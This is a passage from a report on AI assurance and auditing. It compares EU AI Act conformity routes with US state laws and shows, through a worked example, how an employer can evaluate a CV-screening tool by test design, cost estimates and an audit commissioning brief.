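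To address the shortage of skills, they suggest that auditors work in consortia or subcontract, so that one organisation could test for biological risks while another examined security. An accreditation programme would certify auditors at different levels and in different specialities. They would be overseen by an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. This non-profit body would need government approval for its standards and could hold bad auditors to account, for instance by revoking their accreditation.

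The UK government took a more gradual approach in its September 2025 roadmap. It planned to bring together professional and standards bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for AI assurance. These would be a step towards certifying or registering the people who do the work. The government also planned work on what information assessors need from the companies they examine, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

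A code of ethics could stop an assessor from overselling a narrow result, and a skills framework would help buyers recognise one who lacks the necessary expertise. Neither would make an unwilling company grant access. Standards for access would help more, particularly if they specified what an assessor must see before giving each kind of conclusion. If a company withheld the survey questions, for example, its reviewer could then report that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion, instead of having to negotiate for the questions as a favour.

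## Which exercises does the law require, and from whom?

Anthropic chose to give METR access. A law can remove that choice, though lawmakers often let the company do the required work itself. The EU AI Act is the best example because it requires all four exercises, in separate provisions and from different parties. Providers must test their systems and run a quality management system, some deployers must assess the impact on fundamental rights, and an independent body must certify some systems.

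### High-risk systems and the new dates

Most of these duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, divides into standalone systems and systems embedded in products. The standalone group covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Examples in the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, so a tool that sifts job applications is in this group. The product group covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, or is itself such a product.

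The duties for standalone systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for products. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

A system already on the market by then is exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. If the sifting company first sells version 4 in November 2027, it could keep selling that version to private employers for years without a conformity assessment, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. A system intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if its design hasn't changed. The exemption spares companies from redoing work, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline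 and put off improvements, including ones that would make the tool fairer.

### The provider's own testing and management

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and update its analysis with what it learns after release. As part of this process, it must test the system before putting it on the market, against metrics and thresholds that it defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose.

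The Act therefore makes it a legal duty to set the threshold before seeing the result, but doesn't specify what the threshold must be. The sifting company could choose a limit of 3% or 5% for wrongful rejections, provided it could defend the remaining risk as acceptable.

Article 17 requires a documented quality management system that includes a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for design, testing and data management, a way to report serious incidents, and a record of who is responsible for what. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies meet parts of this duty in a simplified way, but only if they have no partner or linked companies. A sifting company with 30 staff would probably qualify if it were independent, but would not if a large corporation owned it.

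Article 17 requires the provider to build a management system. Article 43 covers the review of that system and sets out how the provider must demonstrate conformity before selling the product.

### Internal control

Under the first of Article 43's two routes, the provider assesses itself. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, a page on a reference site for the Act, gives three steps:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
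2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements, which cover matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.
3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the system, and its monitoring after release, are consistent with that documentation.

The first step is a governance review, and the second relies on test results. If all three steps succeed, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and puts the CE mark on the system. The provider usually also has to register a standalone system in an EU database.

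The result is a declaration by the provider, in ISO/IEC 17000 terms, rather than a certificate. The CE mark on a sifting tool is therefore based only on the provider's own statement, though a buyer who sees it could easily assume that somebody independent had approved the tool.

### Assessment by a notified body

The second route involves a notified body, the kind of independent certifier that PIP used for its breast implants. The procedure is in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, and works like this:

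1. The provider applies to a notified body and hands over documentation on its management system and its AI system.
2. The notified body examines whether the management system meets Article 17.
3. It examines the technical documentation. It can inspect the training and test data and ask for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests of its own. As a last resort, it can get access to the model itself.
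4. If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate. This is valid for up to four years for a standalone system and five for a product, and the notified body can renew it after a reassessment.
5. The notified body audits the management system periodically, and the provider needs its approval for changes that could affect compliance.

The provider still signs the declaration and applies the CE mark, but also adds the notified body's identification number. Checking for that number is the quickest way for a buyer to tell the two routes apart.

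The notified body's duty to run tests goes further than what the Court of Justice required of PIP's certifier, which had no general duty to examine the implants. But it applies only when the notified body finds the provider's tests inadequate, so a provider that faked its test reports well enough might never trigger it.

### Most standalone systems need no outside assessor

According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of standalone systems in every category except biometrics follow internal control, which involves no notified body. This covers AI used to underwrite loans or determine eligibility for social benefits, so Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, was wrong to report that these uses require an external conformity assessment. Kahn reported the same requirement for AI that determines medical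 care, but there it depends on the software. Software that decides who is eligible for public healthcare is a standalone system and follows internal control, while diagnostic software may be a medical device that requires external assessment.

| System | Route | Is a notified body involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone systems other than biometrics, including those for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement | Internal control | No |
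| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications | The provider chooses | Only if the provider wants one |
| Other biometric systems | Assessment by a notified body | Yes |
| AI in regulated products | The procedure in the law for that product | It depends on that law |

Biometric systems include those that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or recognise their emotions. If a system intended for the police or immigration authorities needs an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority carries it out instead of a notified body.

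The last row has caused particular confusion about whether a notified body must always be involved. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the law requires a third-party assessment for that product, but some product laws let a manufacturer avoid the notified body by following harmonised standards. The European Union's Omnibus confirms that manufacturers keep this option when they add high-risk AI to the product, provided they also follow standards or specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI. The Omnibus also exempts machinery from most of the Act. The Commission must add equivalent safety rules to the machinery law, and these rules must apply by August 2, 2028.

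One practical reason to let providers assess themselves is that there would probably be long queues if every hiring tool also needed a notified body. AIQI Consortium wrote in an undated FAQ that it knew of no notified bodies for the Act, because most member states hadn't appointed the authorities that would designate them. The Omnibus partly addresses the shortage by allowing bodies that already assess products such as medical devices to assess the AI in them too, if they meet certain conditions. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028.

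The drawback of self-assessment is that nobody outside the company has to look at the sifting tool before it starts rejecting people. Regulators can demand the documentation later and impose fines, which gives the provider a reason to be honest, but they have to examine the documentation first. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend the notified-body route to other standalone systems, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. To judge how well internal control works, the Commission would need regulators to check a good sample of self-assessed systems, including ones that nobody has complained about.

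### When the system changes

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Replacing the model behind the sifting tool could easily count as one. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count. If the documentation explained how the tool would adjust its rankings as recruiters made decisions, and the adjustments stayed within that plan, the provider would not need a new assessment.

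This rule is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 certification, under which a company could replace the model several times between audits. The difference makes sense because the Act's conformity assessment concerns a particular AI system. The rule's weakness under internal control is that the provider decides, at least initially, whether its own modification is substantial.

### Harmonised standards and ISO/IEC 42001

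The Act's requirements are broad. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act doesn't specify what to measure. Harmonised standards fill in such details. These are European standards adopted at the Commission's request to support a particular EU law. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

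VDE's *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a provider of a biometric system needs a notified body where the harmonised standards are missing. Two identical products could therefore face different procedures if one came to market before the standards and the other after.

ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, because it is an international standard that the Commission did not request to support the Act. AIQI Consortium also points out that the standard concerns an organisation's practices and processes, while the Act targets the development and use of individual AI systems. A company can satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 with objectives it sets itself, but Article 17 requires a management system that ensures compliance with the Act. A certified company could still reuse many of its procedures and records, and a European standard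 may refer to parts of ISO/IEC 42001.

The European standards bodies are writing a separate standard for Article 17. They released the draft, prEN 18286, for public comment in October 2025. In July 2026 the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, partly because standards were late. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only once its reference appears in the *Official Journal*, so a draft gives none. A supplier that advertises compliance with prEN 18286 may have prepared well, but a buyer should check for that reference before giving the claim legal weight.

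### The duty to evaluate the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and Article 55 gives the providers of such models extra duties. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, they must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing (red teaming), and must assess and mitigate systemic risks across the EU. The Omnibus did not postpone these duties, which have applied since August 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

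Complying with Article 55 does not result in a certificate, so a company could meet its duty to evaluate its model and still have no independent statement that the model is safe. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, Kahn notes, developers of these models are supposed to give external evaluators free access for testing. Following a code that the Commission considers adequate helps a developer demonstrate compliance, but the Omnibus states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

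No other jurisdiction in Schwab and colleagues' sample requires even this much of model developers. Only 22% of the provisions they found on general-purpose AI were in binding law.

An AI system that is part of a very large platform or search engine also falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments and yearly audits. The Omnibus makes these the starting point for examining the system, although the Commission's AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office must also arrange any third-party assessment the system needs and delegate the work to a notified body, at the provider's expense.

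### Colorado withdraws its impact assessments

The United States has no equivalent general law. Colorado came closest with its 2024 AI Act, which never took effect. The act would have required yearly impact assessments, risk management programmes and reasonable care from companies whose AI made or substantially influenced important decisions about people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026.

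Colorado's replacement law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It keeps transparency and record-keeping duties and gives consumers certain rights. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists no governance requirements in the law, but suggests that companies keep an inventory of their AI tools to help meet the other duties.

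An employer in Denver may therefore have to tell an applicant about its screening tool without having assessed how the tool could affect applicants. The notice could help someone who suspects an unfair rejection, but it comes too late to change the employer's decision to buy the tool.

SB 26-189 is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but enforcement may start later. The AI company xAI has sued, and LawFuel reported in June 2026 that a court had suspended enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has to make that request within 28 days of the state completing its detailed rules, so the start of enforcement depends partly on when the state finishes them.

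New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, still requires a bias test from employers that use certain hiring tools. A company that hires in both New York and Denver could need to publish impact ratios for New York but only provide notices and keep records for Denver.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and, before releasing a new frontier model, a report summarising their risk assessments and the results. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Schwab and colleagues summarise a comparison by Gomez and colleagues that found no duty to report near misses.

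As enacted, SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit. A developer must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in its assessments, but it could comply by reporting that none were. The disclosure still has some value, because customers can compare developers and ask any that used no outside evaluators why.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Amendments brought the act close to California's SB 53, and both laws rely on developers to publish accurate accounts of their own work instead of requiring a certificate.

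### Federal access before release

For the most advanced models, the federal government relies instead on voluntary agreements. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic give government specialists access to major new models before release so that the specialists can test what the models can do and what risks they pose. The agreements do not provide for a certificate that a customer could rely on.

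A customer therefore learns very little from knowing only that the government tested a model before its release. The testers may have found nothing wrong, or they may have found problems that the developer considered acceptable.

The table lists the main duties discussed here and in earlier sections. For the EU's high-risk rules, it describes what will apply from the new dates.

| Legal duty | Exercise | Responsible party | Output |
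|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | System testing, as part of risk management | Provider of a high-risk system | Test results and a record of risks and measures |
| EU AI Act, Article 17 | Quality management system, which is the object of a governance review | Provider of a high-risk system | Documented policies and procedures |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Impact assessment | Certain deployers, including public bodies | An assessment and a notification to the regulator |
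| EU AI Act, Article 43, internal control | Conformity assessment by the provider | Provider of a high-risk system | A declaration of conformity |
| EU AI Act, Article 43, notified body | Certification | Notified body, on the provider's application | A certificate, followed by the provider's declaration |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | System testing and systemic risk assessment | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Documented evaluations and measures against risks |
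| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Mainly governance review | Independent auditor, paid by the platform | A yearly audit report |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | System testing for bias | Independent auditor; the employer must have the audit done | A published summary with impact ratios |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | None of the four | Developers and deployers | Notices and records |
| California, SB 53 | Risk assessment, with disclosure of any outside evaluation | Large frontier developers | A published framework, reports on new models and incident reports |
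| New York State, RAISE Act | Risk management and disclosure | Large frontier developers | A published framework and incident reports |
| None: US federal access agreements are voluntary | System testing before release | Government testers, with access from the developer | Test findings, without a certificate |

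## How does an organisation decide which exercise it needs?

A legal duty settles only part of the choice. New York City can require a bias audit of a hiring tool, for example, without telling an employer whether the tool is worth buying. Asking seven questions in order usually shows which exercise to commission:

1. What decision will the result inform, and who will rely on it?
2. What exact claim must the evidence support?
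3. Is that claim about a system, an organisation or a use?
4. Do agreed criteria exist?
5. Does a law require a particular exercise?
6. How independent must the work be?
7. What change would make the result out of date?

A hypothetical employer with offices in Paris and New York City wants to buy a tool for screening CVs. It receives 6,000 applications a year and interviews 600 people. The tool would score every CV, and recruiters would read only those above a cut-off score. The vendor offers an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a benchmark report, in which the tool agreed with experienced recruiters on 92% of 5,000 CVs.

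### The decision and the claim

An organisation doesn't need an exercise if the result wouldn't change what anyone does. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) advises people to start with a clear goal. The employer could write: "If the tool rejects more than 3% of the people we would have interviewed, we won't buy it." If nobody will agree to a sentence like that, the employer has probably already decided to buy the tool and should spend the money on monitoring it in use.

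The choice also depends on who will read the result. The head of recruitment can question the testers and ask them to look again, so a short internal report may be enough for her. An applicant or a regulator may see only the published document, so it needs to explain its methods and criteria.

"The tool is trustworthy" is too vague a claim to support. The employer might replace it with four others:

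- The tool rejects no more than 3% of the applicants our recruiters would have interviewed.
- It selects men and women, and people of different ethnic groups, at similar rates.
- The vendor tests each new version before releasing it.
- An applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects can get a person to look again.

Writing this list might take an hour, and it probably narrows the choice more than any other step.

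### The object and the criteria

Error rates and selection rates are properties of a system, so the employer needs tests to establish them. Testing releases is a practice of the vendor's organisation, so checking that it happens calls for a governance review or a certificate based on one. Whether applicants can get a second look depends on how the employer uses the tool. An impact assessment can help the employer design that safeguard, and someone must check later that recruiters are operating it.

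The employer therefore needs some evidence of each kind, but it doesn't have to produce all of it itself. For instance, it can't easily review the vendor's management, so a certificate issued by someone else is useful.

Certification also depends on agreed criteria. ACCA and EY warn that vague and subjective criteria can make it difficult to provide any assurance. The UK government's guidance shows that a bias audit requires people to agree on what "bias" means in this setting, how to measure it, and how much is acceptable. If the employer and the vendor disagree about who counts as a qualified applicant, a certificate for "accuracy" would be premature.

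The employer should begin with an open inquiry. Recruiters in Paris might point out that the hiring tool may not recognise French vocational diplomas, which nobody in New York had considered. The employer can turn that concern into a criterion by setting a separate error limit for applicants with those diplomas. Bogen recommends using broad inquiries in this way.

Even when good criteria exist, certification is worthwhile mainly if many people need to rely on the same conclusion. A vendor with 500 customers may save money by paying for one certificate, while an employer making a single purchase needs a test result.

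### Legal duties and independence

In New York, the employer would almost certainly need a bias audit, because under its plan a low score alone would keep an applicant's CV from a recruiter. The vendor can hire the independent auditor, but the finance magazine CFO (2023) reported that the employer has to contribute its own data. This employer has none yet, so its first audit would have to use other employers' data.

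From December 2027, the EU's rules for high-risk systems will make the vendor responsible for the conformity assessment, and a private employer will not need a fundamental rights impact assessment. Organisations using high-risk systems must still assign human oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and support, as the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) notes. EU data protection law already requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to pose a high risk to people. Automated scoring of job applicants very probably qualifies, so the employer should combine that assessment with its broader one.

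How independent the work must be depends on who would have reason to doubt it. In the same talk, Bogen says that not every assessment needs a completely disinterested third party. The employer's own staff can test the tool before purchase, because the employer will suffer if the tool misses good candidates. But a manager who has championed the tool shouldn't run the test.

When the audience has strong grounds for distrust, the organisation may have to give up control over who does the work. Bogen describes a 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Department of Justice that required an outside reviewer to verify the company's compliance reports. Meta could propose a reviewer, but the government could refuse and ask a court to choose another.

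### What would end the result's usefulness

Before it signs the contract, the employer should list the changes that would trigger a new test. A new model is the obvious one. Raising the cut-off score would also change how many good applicants the tool rejects, even with the same software, and using the tool for a different kind of job might too.

This affects the choice of exercise as well as its timing. If the vendor updates the tool every month, the results of an expensive annual test will usually apply to an old version, so a cheaper test that the employer can rerun itself would be more useful. Bogen also argues that assessments before launch are critical, but that the most actionable findings tend to come from independent work on systems in real use. The employer should therefore reserve part of its budget for after the launch.

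### Common purposes

The UK government's guidance suggests an exercise for each of three purposes: a conformity assessment against a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 to show good internal governance, an impact assessment to understand the risks of a system the organisation is buying, and a compliance audit for data protection. The table extends this to eight purposes.

| Purpose | Start with | Usually add | Mistake to avoid |
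|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between models | System testing, with the same tasks for each model | A check of how each supplier handles updates | Relying on a public benchmark that doesn't resemble the work |
| Approving a release | System testing against a limit set beforehand | A record that the person approving it saw the results | Changing the limit after seeing the result |
| Deciding whether to use AI at all | Impact assessment | Tests of the present process as well as the AI system | Comparing the AI system with a perfect process |
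| Satisfying a board | Governance review | Test results for the riskiest systems | Showing the board a certificate without the open problems |
| Answering a customer's questionnaire | Existing evidence that fits each question | ISO/IEC 42001 certification, if many customers ask for it | Answering a question about a product with a certificate for a management system |
| Entering a regulated market | The conformity assessment that the law requires | The tests and management system it depends on | Assuming that a voluntary certificate meets the legal duty |
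| Obtaining insurance | A question to the insurer about what it accepts | Governance review, incident records and test results | Paying for an audit before asking |
| Investigating an incident | Governance review, plus tests of the version involved | An assessment of who was harmed and how to help them | Testing only the repaired version |

The order matters most after an incident. If the CV-screening tool suddenly rejects every applicant from one university, the vendor should save a copy of the faulty version, its settings and its logs, then fix the tool immediately. Without that copy, testers may be unable to reproduce the failure, and reviewers may never learn whether anyone had noticed it earlier.

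The right exercise for an insurer depends on what it covers. One insurer might care mainly about discrimination claims, for which test results by group would help, while another might want to know who can switch the system off.

### What the vendor's documents are worth

The vendor's certificate concerns its management, so it doesn't show how many good applicants the tool rejects.

The benchmark report is closer to what the employer wants to know, but 92% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. If the recruiters in the benchmark would have interviewed 500 of the 5,000 applicants, a tool that rejected everybody would have agreed with them on the other 4,500, or 90%.

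The real tool disagreed with the recruiters on 400 CVs. If the recruiters would have interviewed 300 of those applicants, the tool missed 60% of the 500 good applicants. If they would have interviewed only 20, it missed 4%. Both results are consistent with 92% agreement, so the employer has to ask for separate counts of wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted applicants.

| What the employer wants to know | Certificate | Benchmark report | What the employer still needs |
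|---|---|---|---|
| Does the vendor control its releases? | Some evidence, if the scope covers the tool | No evidence | A contract that requires notice of changes |
| How many good applicants does the tool reject? | No evidence | Unclear from agreement alone | The separate counts and its own test |
| Does it treat groups differently? | No evidence | Only if it gives results by group | A New York bias audit and a test in Paris |
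| Does it suit these jobs and languages? | No evidence | Only if the CVs were similar | Its own test |
| Can a rejected applicant get a second look? | No evidence | No evidence | A procedure of its own |
| Is the tool better than hiring another recruiter? | No evidence | No evidence | An impact assessment that compares them |

The employer should then ask the vendor for:

- the certificate's full scope, the statement of applicability and the certifier's name
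- the version and settings in the benchmark, and whether they match the product on sale
- the number of good applicants the tool rejected, by job type and language
- who chose the benchmark CVs and who decided which applicants were good
- its latest New York bias audit, including whose data the auditor used
- notice before each model change, and time to rerun tests
- records of individual scores, in case an applicant complains
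- its plan for the EU conformity assessment, including whether it expects its current version to be exempt

A vendor may have good reasons to withhold some of this, such as protecting other customers' confidential data. If the vendor can't say which version it tested, the employer should go no further.

### The order of the buyer's work

The employer should start with a short impact assessment, because it costs little and might give the employer a reason to drop the project. The employer might find that hiring another recruiter would solve the same problem, or that applicants in Paris would have no practical way to challenge a rejection.

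The employer can then test the tool on last year's applications from the 600 people it interviewed. Its 3% limit would allow 18 wrongful rejections, but a tool with a true rate above 3% could easily reject 18 or fewer of these people by chance. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 3%, the employer should look for about ten rejections or fewer.

This test treats the recruiters' past decisions as correct. If they overlooked good applicants with unusual careers, a tool that overlooks the same people will pass. Another recruiter could read a random sample of last year's rejected CVs, without seeing the original decisions, to find out how often good applicants were overlooked.

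The Paris office also needs a different bias test from New York's. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data when they need it to detect and correct bias, but the European Commission notes that EU data protection law otherwise prohibits using such data. The employer is a deployer, not a provider, so it could start with CVs that differ only in the applicant's name.

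If the results are good enough, the employer updates its impact assessment and decides whether to buy. Before using the tool in New York, it must have a current bias audit, publish the summary and give applicants at least ten business days' notice. It could then have recruiters read 50 randomly chosen rejected CVs each month. At two minutes each, that would take less than two hours, and the recruiters would see problems that last year's applications could not show.

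### Costs and time

Most published prices come from people who sell the work. Langley wrote *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (2026) for a bias-audit firm. ISMS.online's *What Does ISO 42001 Certification Actually Cost?* comes from a supplier of compliance software, and Elevate Consult's *ISO 42001 Certification Cost Breakdown* comes from a consultancy. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) is a certifier's price list for assessments under the EU AI Act.

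| Work | Price | Time | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York bias audit of one tool | About $1,500–2,000 from independent auditors; five figures for complex work by large firms | Not stated | Langley, whose firm charges $1,950 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification, 1–50 staff | £8,000–15,000 | 3–5 audit days | ISMS.online |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification, 51–250 staff | £15,000–30,000 | 5–10 audit days | ISMS.online |
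| First ISO/IEC 42001 certification, 50–200 staff | $85,000–150,000 | 4–12 months | Elevate Consult |
| Third-party assessment of an AI system's technical documents under the EU AI Act | €4,356 a day, plus an application fee from €6,535 | At least 3 days | BSI |

The two estimates for a medium-sized company differ widely even after currency conversion. They may cover different work, because a company with few policies has to spend months preparing before an auditor arrives. Anyone comparing quotes should ask whether the price includes preparation, the auditor's fees and the yearly visits after the first audit. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, each yearly visit takes about a third as long as the first audit, or roughly two to five days or more.

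The EU lets the CV-screening vendor assess itself, which saves it the fees of a notified body. For comparison, BSI would charge a small biometrics company with one site about €27,000 for four days on its management system and three on its technical documents. That includes the application fee and a year's management fee, after a 15% discount for small companies. BSI was still working towards designation as a notified body when it published these fees in October 2025.

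Estimates of the total cost of complying with the EU's high-risk rules differ much more. The European Commission repeated its 2021 estimate of about €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification in some cases, but acknowledged that reliable calculations did not yet exist. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry association campaigning for lighter rules, put the cost for a small or medium-sized developer at up to €319,000 at first and €150,000 a year afterwards, and attributed these figures to the Commission's own analysis.

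Much of the gap probably comes from the quality management system. CEPS (2021), a think tank that had studied these costs for the Commission, estimated that a new system would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. But a company would pay the full amount only if it had no such system. A medical software company with an existing quality system can therefore expect to pay much less than a start-up without one.

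The buyer's costs are lower. It might pay around $2,000 for the New York audit, or nothing directly if the vendor commissions it. The impact assessment and the test on old applications mostly take staff time.

### A prototype that combines the work

Paying separately for each exercise can leave gaps between them. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a prototype in which one outside team would examine both how people built a system and what it produces. The prototype has four parts: a chart of who is responsible at each stage, interview questions, a grid for grading the work and a template for the final report.

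The assessors first identify leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and members of affected communities. They interview these people about every stage of the system's life, starting with whether to use AI for the problem at all, and collect data, code, models and documents. They then grade each topic from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for process and outcome.

One topic in the grid is whether the system fits the organisation's existing work. A team gets the lowest process grade if it never considered how people do the task now. It gets the lowest outcome grade if the current method is better than the AI system in every relevant respect. The CV-screening employer could use this part of the grid before contacting a vendor.

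The final report gives the whole system one of four ratings. The lowest means that the assessors did not have enough access to evaluate the system. The other three mean that the system falls short of baseline expectations, meets them without evidence of best practice, or meets best practice too. The separate rating for inadequate access is a good idea because it stops a company from getting a vague pass when evidence is missing.

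Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. The first was a private company's tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already abandoned without putting it into use. One of the four employees interviewed said the business had pushed the project aggressively to show it was doing something with AI, and another described "building something that no one was asking for". The company had not properly consulted the intended users at the start, and they responded poorly to the tool in testing.

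The second system, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. Seven people gave interviews. One user wanted concrete information about the model's later effects on people but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on the system, and interviewees sometimes struggled to remember or explain early decisions.

Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance also heard a ten-minute presentation of the prototype and commented on it. Most found it comprehensive, and several thought that experienced professionals could learn it easily. But one repeatedly called it too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Three suggested changes for companies that use models built by others, as the CV-screening employer does. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance.

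Users had trouble with some questions too. A housing worker without a technical background wasn't sure that their answers had helped, and doubted that people seeking housing would understand the questions. Nobody from an affected community took part in the trials, so that doubt remains untested.

The trials tested the interviews much better than the examination of outcomes, because Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documents. An assessor with so little evidence would apparently have to choose "inadequate access" on the prototype's own scale. The researchers describe their findings as exploratory and say showing real effectiveness would take a long-term comparison. The accountancy firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors the Carnegie Mellon centre that funded the research, along with the US standards agency NIST.

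Their advice on timing is still persuasive. They suggest that an organisation with little money assess a project early, while changes are cheap and people remember the reasons for their decisions. In the document-tagging case, a few conversations with the intended users might have saved the company from building the tool.

### What a small organisation can afford

A company with 15 employees can't pay for four formal exercises every time it buys software. Bogen acknowledges that outside experts can be expensive and that smaller organisations face harder choices. The UK government's guidance allows low-risk uses to use fewer techniques than high-risk ones.

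A small employer buying the same screening tool could do the following in a few days:

1. Write two pages on why it wants the tool, whom the tool could harm, what the alternatives are and how a rejected applicant can reach a person.
2. Read the vendor's certificate and test report, and ask for the missing counts.
3. Run the tool on past applications that include about 60 people it would want to interview.
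4. Name someone who can switch the tool off, and have that person read a few rejected CVs every month.
5. Set a date to look at all of this again.

The third step detects large problems well but often misses small ones. If the tool wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants, a test on 60 of them will almost certainly reveal the problem. If the true rate is 1%, the test has about a 55% chance of showing no wrongful rejections. A small employer can usually accept that uncertainty, since at a 1% rate the tool would wrongly reject very few of its applicants.

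An organisation doesn't need its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to buy a tool. It must meet any legal duties, but it can ask the vendor to do much of the work. Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, told CFO that smaller companies should pass New York's audit requirements to the vendor because they won't have enough data for a real audit. Brown's firm sells such audits, but he is right about the data. DSIT has planned an AI Essentials Toolkit to help start-ups and small companies in the UK.

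This minimum should grow with the possible harm, whatever the size of the organisation. A five-person recruitment agency that uses an AI tool to screen 200,000 applicants for its clients could do far more harm than a factory with 500 workers that uses the same tool for 40 CVs a year. If the agency can't afford to test the tool properly, it shouldn't let the tool reject people without human review.

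### The commissioning brief

Once an organisation has chosen an exercise, it should write down the terms before asking for quotes. Otherwise one firm may price three days of interviews and another three weeks of testing, and the cheaper quote will look better.

Contract terms on the auditor's independence need particular care. In the Pymetrics audit mentioned earlier, the company paid the researchers' university through a research grant before they delivered their results. According to Bogen, the researchers published the contract, audit protocol and budget, and the company could remove proprietary information but not edit the findings. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement for apparent conflicts of interest. Few employers will go this far, but any of them can promise to pay the same fee whatever the auditor finds.

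After a year of using the screening tool, the employer might commission an outside audit that covers New York's requirements and its own 3% limit. Its brief could look like this:

| Item | What the employer writes |
|---|---|
| Object and version | Version 5 of the screening tool, with a cut-off score of 60, for office jobs in New York |
| Criteria | Impact ratios as the city's rules define them, and wrongful rejection of no more than 3% of the applicants our recruiters would interview |
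| Access | All scores and hiring decisions from the past year, the vendor's record of changes, a random sample of rejected CVs and interviews with two recruiters |
| Independence | No financial interest in the employer or the vendor; a fixed fee whatever the result; the auditor chooses the sample |
| Output | A conclusion on each criterion, with the sample size, the uncertainty and a list of anything the auditor could not examine |
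| Publication | The employer publishes the full report without applicants' personal data, may correct factual errors and may not edit the conclusions |
| Expiry | Twelve months, or earlier if the vendor replaces the model, the employer changes the cut-off score or recruiters use the tool for other kinds of jobs |
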